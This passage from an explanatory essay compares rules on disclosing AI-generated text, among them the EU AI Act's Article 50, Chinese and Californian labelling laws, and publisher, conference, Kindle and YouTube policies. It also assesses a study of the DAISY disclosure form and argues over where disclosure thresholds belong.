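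Deployers had no such grace period. The guidelines limit the extra time to marking, although an earlier question-and-answer page on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* could be read as giving it to deployers too, because it mentions the extra time straight after describing both groups' duties. A deployer doesn't have to label text published before 2 August, but must label text written before that date and published after it.

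Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The code of practice is voluntary and adds no duties. Companies that sign it can use its measures to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the AI companies that signed the part on marking. Lufthansa and Getty Images are among those that signed the part on labelling.

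The providers' marks may affect hidden AI use more than the deployers' labels do. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic's watermark for Claude contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation, and that other signatories are to introduce watermarks too. These watermarks make exposure more likely even for people who have no duty to disclose. But because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts, the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and many emails are shorter than that.

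### What the Act means for workplace documents

The Act's new rules don't require employees to declare AI's help in a memo. Readers could easily think otherwise because The Next Web mentioned the rules in its article on the survey, but the article correctly said that they target deepfakes and synthetic media "rather than workplace documents".

That description leaves out the duty on public-interest text, which covers some workplace documents. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI-altered corporate report that a listed company publishes on its website for investors. The report needs no label if qualified staff have reviewed it and the company takes editorial responsibility. The duty doesn't cover a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations, even if AI wrote part of it.

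### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, reach further than the EU's. AI services must put a visible or audible label on output that could mislead the public and record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for this metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it themselves. The rules have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed, so a newspaper might have to label an article in China that it could publish without a label in France.

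California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting content their systems made. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and added duties for large online platforms from 2027. The law doesn't cover text or require people who use AI to disclose it, so a Californian can publish a chatbot's essay under their own name without breaking it, although using AI to defraud someone could break other laws.

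### Journals and conferences

Academic publishers make their rules a condition of publication. The author guidelines that Oxford University Press announced in September 2026 apply to books and journal articles. According to Heaton, authors must disclose "any significant use of AI tools" and check whatever the AI generated. They don't have to report minor uses, such as correcting commas, but they must decide for themselves what counts as significant, and most researchers in the publisher's survey were already unclear about that.

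De Bie, who serves on a journal's editorial board, says Springer told the board that AI statements would be required for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. All forbid listing an AI system as an author. Most don't require disclosure of help with grammar or style, but do require it when AI generates text, code, figures or ideas.

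Computer science conferences are less consistent. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences, and 21 of those cite or quote the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) rule. It requires authors to disclose fully any use of AI to create content and advises them to disclose when in doubt. Two other large societies, AAAI and IEEE, require disclosure of any AI use but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four societies in the study specifies what details a statement should contain. The policies have changed only slightly since early 2023, despite enormous changes in the tools.

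### Books, videos and offices

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, requires authors to tell Amazon if a book's text, images or translation are AI-generated, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to report using AI to brainstorm or to edit text they wrote themselves, which Amazon classes as AI-assisted. Most of Use.AI's respondents would call AI-generated material their own after revising it, but they would still have to report it to Amazon. The rule doesn't require a notice to readers in the book.

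YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI-made or AI-altered content that is realistic enough to fool someone, such as a scene in which a real person seems to say something they never said. They needn't disclose obviously unrealistic animation or the use of AI to write a script, so the YouTube creator in Herasymov's success story wouldn't have to mention that AI had written the script.

Employers can set their own disclosure rules for their documents. Typical policies list the AI tools staff may use, bar staff from entering confidential data and make them responsible for checking the output. Some also require staff to say when AI produced a substantial part of a document, which is close to the threshold Herasymov proposed. Many are vague about disclosure, and The Next Web concludes that workplaces don't yet have clear enough rules. Even without a rule, an employee can't lie about using AI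 if a manager asks.

The table sorts these duties by what triggers them.

| Trigger | Rule | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Any new submission | Springer's planned statements | Author |
| Any use to create content | ACM policy | Author |
| Any AI-generated content posted online | China's labelling rules | AI service, platform and person posting |
| Any generated image, video or audio | California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI provider |
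| Any generated output beyond standard editing | EU AI Act, marking | AI provider |
| Significant use | Oxford University Press guidelines | Author |
| AI-generated text, images or translation, even if edited | Kindle Direct Publishing | Author |
| Public-interest text without human review | EU AI Act, text | Deployer |
| Realistic imitation | EU AI Act, deepfakes | Deployer |
| Realistic imitation | YouTube | Uploader |

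### Four cases

Someone in Spain who has a chatbot write an email to a friend has no duty to mention it, because the use is personal and the email is private. If they write to a customer instead, the use is professional, but Article 50 still doesn't apply because the email is private correspondence. Only an employer's policy or an agreement with the customer could require disclosure. A political newsletter emailed to thousands of subscribers is different because it probably counts as published.

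The analyst's warehouse report is AI-made and the analyst barely checked it, but sending it to the board without a label breaks no AI law because the report stays inside the company. The employer's own rules may still forbid this. If the company were listed and put the report on its website for investors, the report would need either a label or a proper review, which means more than correcting a supplier's name.

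Suppose a French newspaper has a chatbot draft an article on hospital waiting times. An editor who knows the subject checks the figures and sources, rewrites two paragraphs and approves the article. The newspaper can publish it without mentioning AI, as long as readers can find out who is responsible for it. If the chatbot then rewrites the opening to make it livelier, the newspaper must either review the article again or label it. The newspaper's code of conduct may require a label in any case.

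For a journal paper, the publisher's rule matters most. A paper on vaccine safety could count as public-interest text, but the European Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, and the journal normally takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 could therefore allow the authors not to disclose their use of AI, but they could still break the journal's policy. Oxford University Press would almost certainly expect them to disclose that a chatbot drafted their discussion section, but probably not that it corrected their prepositions. A preprint has less protection under the Act because authors post it before peer review, and they might have to rely on their own careful review.

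Not disclosing AI use would clearly break a rule only in the last of these cases, and even then it depends on how much the AI did. Most of Use.AI's respondents don't write journal papers, so staying silent, as they intend to, would usually go against an expectation rather than a law.

### Whether rules raise disclosure

He and Bu and others found low rates of disclosure in scientific journals, many of which already required it. These rates are discouraging, but they don't show that the rules had no effect, because disclosure might have been even rarer without them.

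The published counts don't provide a good comparison of disclosure before and after a rule took effect. Declared AI use rose at the JAMA Network journals, but the journals asked the same question throughout, so a new rule can't explain the rise. Mohapatra and Pruthi compared two computer science conferences and found a higher disclosure rate at the one that encouraged a separate section on AI. But that conference was also later, and the researchers counted all of its submissions but only the other's accepted papers.

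Researchers could better measure the effect of a disclosure rule by comparing Springer's journals, after its planned change, with similar journals that keep their old rules. Suppose disclosure rises from 5% to 20% of papers at the journals with a new requirement, and from 5% to 12% at the others over the same months. The rule would account for the difference of about 8 percentage points if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Researchers would also need to estimate AI use in both groups, because the rule might persuade some authors not to use AI, which would reduce disclosures without making anyone less honest.

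De Bie's emails to mathematicians amount to a small test of asking people directly. In a few months, anyone could check how many of the 85 papers without a statement have added one. The count would be only rough evidence without a comparison group, but it would show what authors did after a polite request. Hwang and colleagues' experiment with freelancers suggests that written policies affect what people intend to disclose, but it didn't measure what they actually disclosed.

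### A form that asks better questions

Authors may disclose more if disclosure is easier. DAISY is a web form where authors rate their AI use as none, low, medium or high for each of six tasks: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They can add a note for each task, and they also enter the tools they used, the data they gave those tools and how people checked the output. The form then generates a disclosure statement that they can edit. Ahmetoglu and colleagues estimate that filling in the form takes five to ten minutes.

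Eleven academics helped design it, and eight of them had never written such a statement. One said they would never think to declare language corrections, then remembered also asking AI for catchier titles. Some worried that an author could write "used to improve grammar" to hide much more extensive use.

To test the DAISY form, 31 researchers each chose a paper they had helped to write and wrote a disclosure statement for it, first unaided and then with DAISY. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each statement for six items: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, why, how much, and whether they took responsibility for the content. On average, the unaided statements contained 1.90 of the six items, and those written with DAISY contained 4.42.

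| Item | Unaided statements | DAISY's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Name of tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version | 19% | 42% |
| Location in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% |
| Responsibility | 16% | 81% |

About three-quarters of the gain came from location, extent and responsibility. Purpose, arguably the most important item for a reader, hardly changed because most people had already included it. The study's design also guaranteed part of the gain, because the researchers based both the form and the six items on publishers' policies. Everyone used the form second, so practice may have helped too. But before writing unaided, participants had read a definition that mentioned most of the six items, and they still left most of them out.

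One author's two disclosures are more persuasive than the averages. The author first wrote that ChatGPT had assisted with grammar edits, but after using the form reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another participant had thought no disclosure was necessary until the form's questions reminded them of AI translation and advanced grammar tools. Apparently, some disclosures are incomplete because people forget they used a tool or never thought of it as AI.

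Participants rated their comfort with submitting their statement at 6.68 out of 10 for the unaided version and 8.00 for the edited DAISY version, but the differences between versions weren't statistically significant. The form made people reveal more, but that didn't seem to put them off. Nearly half preferred the edited version, and nine of the 31 preferred what they had written alone. One participant complained that the automatic text sounded "like a robot".

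The study can't show whether DAISY would reduce concealment. Everyone in it had agreed to write a statement, and nobody checked the statements against records of what the AI had done. Someone who wants to hide AI use can select "none" six times. A journal could test this by giving half its authors the form and the other half an empty box, then comparing how many in each group disclose any AI use.

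### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for reporting every use is that people are poor judges of which uses matter. They tend to overrate their own share of the work, and a rule that covers only "significant" use leaves the decision to the person who benefits from staying silent. A rule that covers everything is also easy to understand. If people who didn't use AI have to say so as well, as De Bie recommends, readers can no longer mistake a missing statement for a sign of honest work without AI. Small uses can also matter. In a survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, computer scientists gave fairly high ratings to disclosing the use of AI to translate a paper or clean a dataset, and Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that both can introduce subtle errors.

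A duty to report every use of AI would also produce many unnecessary reports, and Herasymov opposes one as impractical. According to Heaton, the researchers in the Oxford University Press survey who had gained most from AI were also the most worried about the paperwork. Readers who see "AI improved the grammar" on every paper may stop reading the statements and miss one that mentions invented data. Such a rule can also be unfair. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people disclosed that AI had only proofread their work, so honest people would lose trust over trivial help while others said nothing. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing a translation may reveal to reviewers that an author isn't a native English speaker, and they suggest hiding that part of the statement during review.

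One group of researchers proposes basing the disclosure threshold on tasks. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that averaged at least 3.5 out of 5 in their survey, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only three tasks fall in the mandatory group: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Disclosure is only recommended for drafting parts of a paper, so an author could have a chatbot write several sections without having to mention it. The cut-offs are the researchers' own suggestion, and a survey of 109 volunteers is a weak basis for a rule.

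A list of tasks also leaves out how closely the author supervised the AI. The survey's respondents wanted disclosure more when the AI did most of the work (ratings rose by 0.49 on average) and less when the author did most of it (ratings fell by 0.44). Proposing a hypothesis averaged 3.54, but with close supervision it would fall to about 3.1 and drop out of the mandatory group.

Disclosure rules that name specific tasks are better than rules that ask about "significant" use, because they give authors less room to excuse themselves. The template that Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend makes authors list which of the tasks that require disclosure they used AI for and which they didn't, so they can't hide one without making a false statement. That may make a list of things AI didn't do worth a little tedium, though respondents rated it the least necessary detail in a disclosure. Disclosure should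 also be mandatory for drafting, at least when whole passages of the AI's text remain in the final version.

A company could do the same by having the cover sheet of any report to its board ask whether AI wrote whole sections and who checked the figures. The analyst would then have to either lie to the board or admit that a chatbot wrote nearly all of the warehouse report and that nobody had checked the rents.
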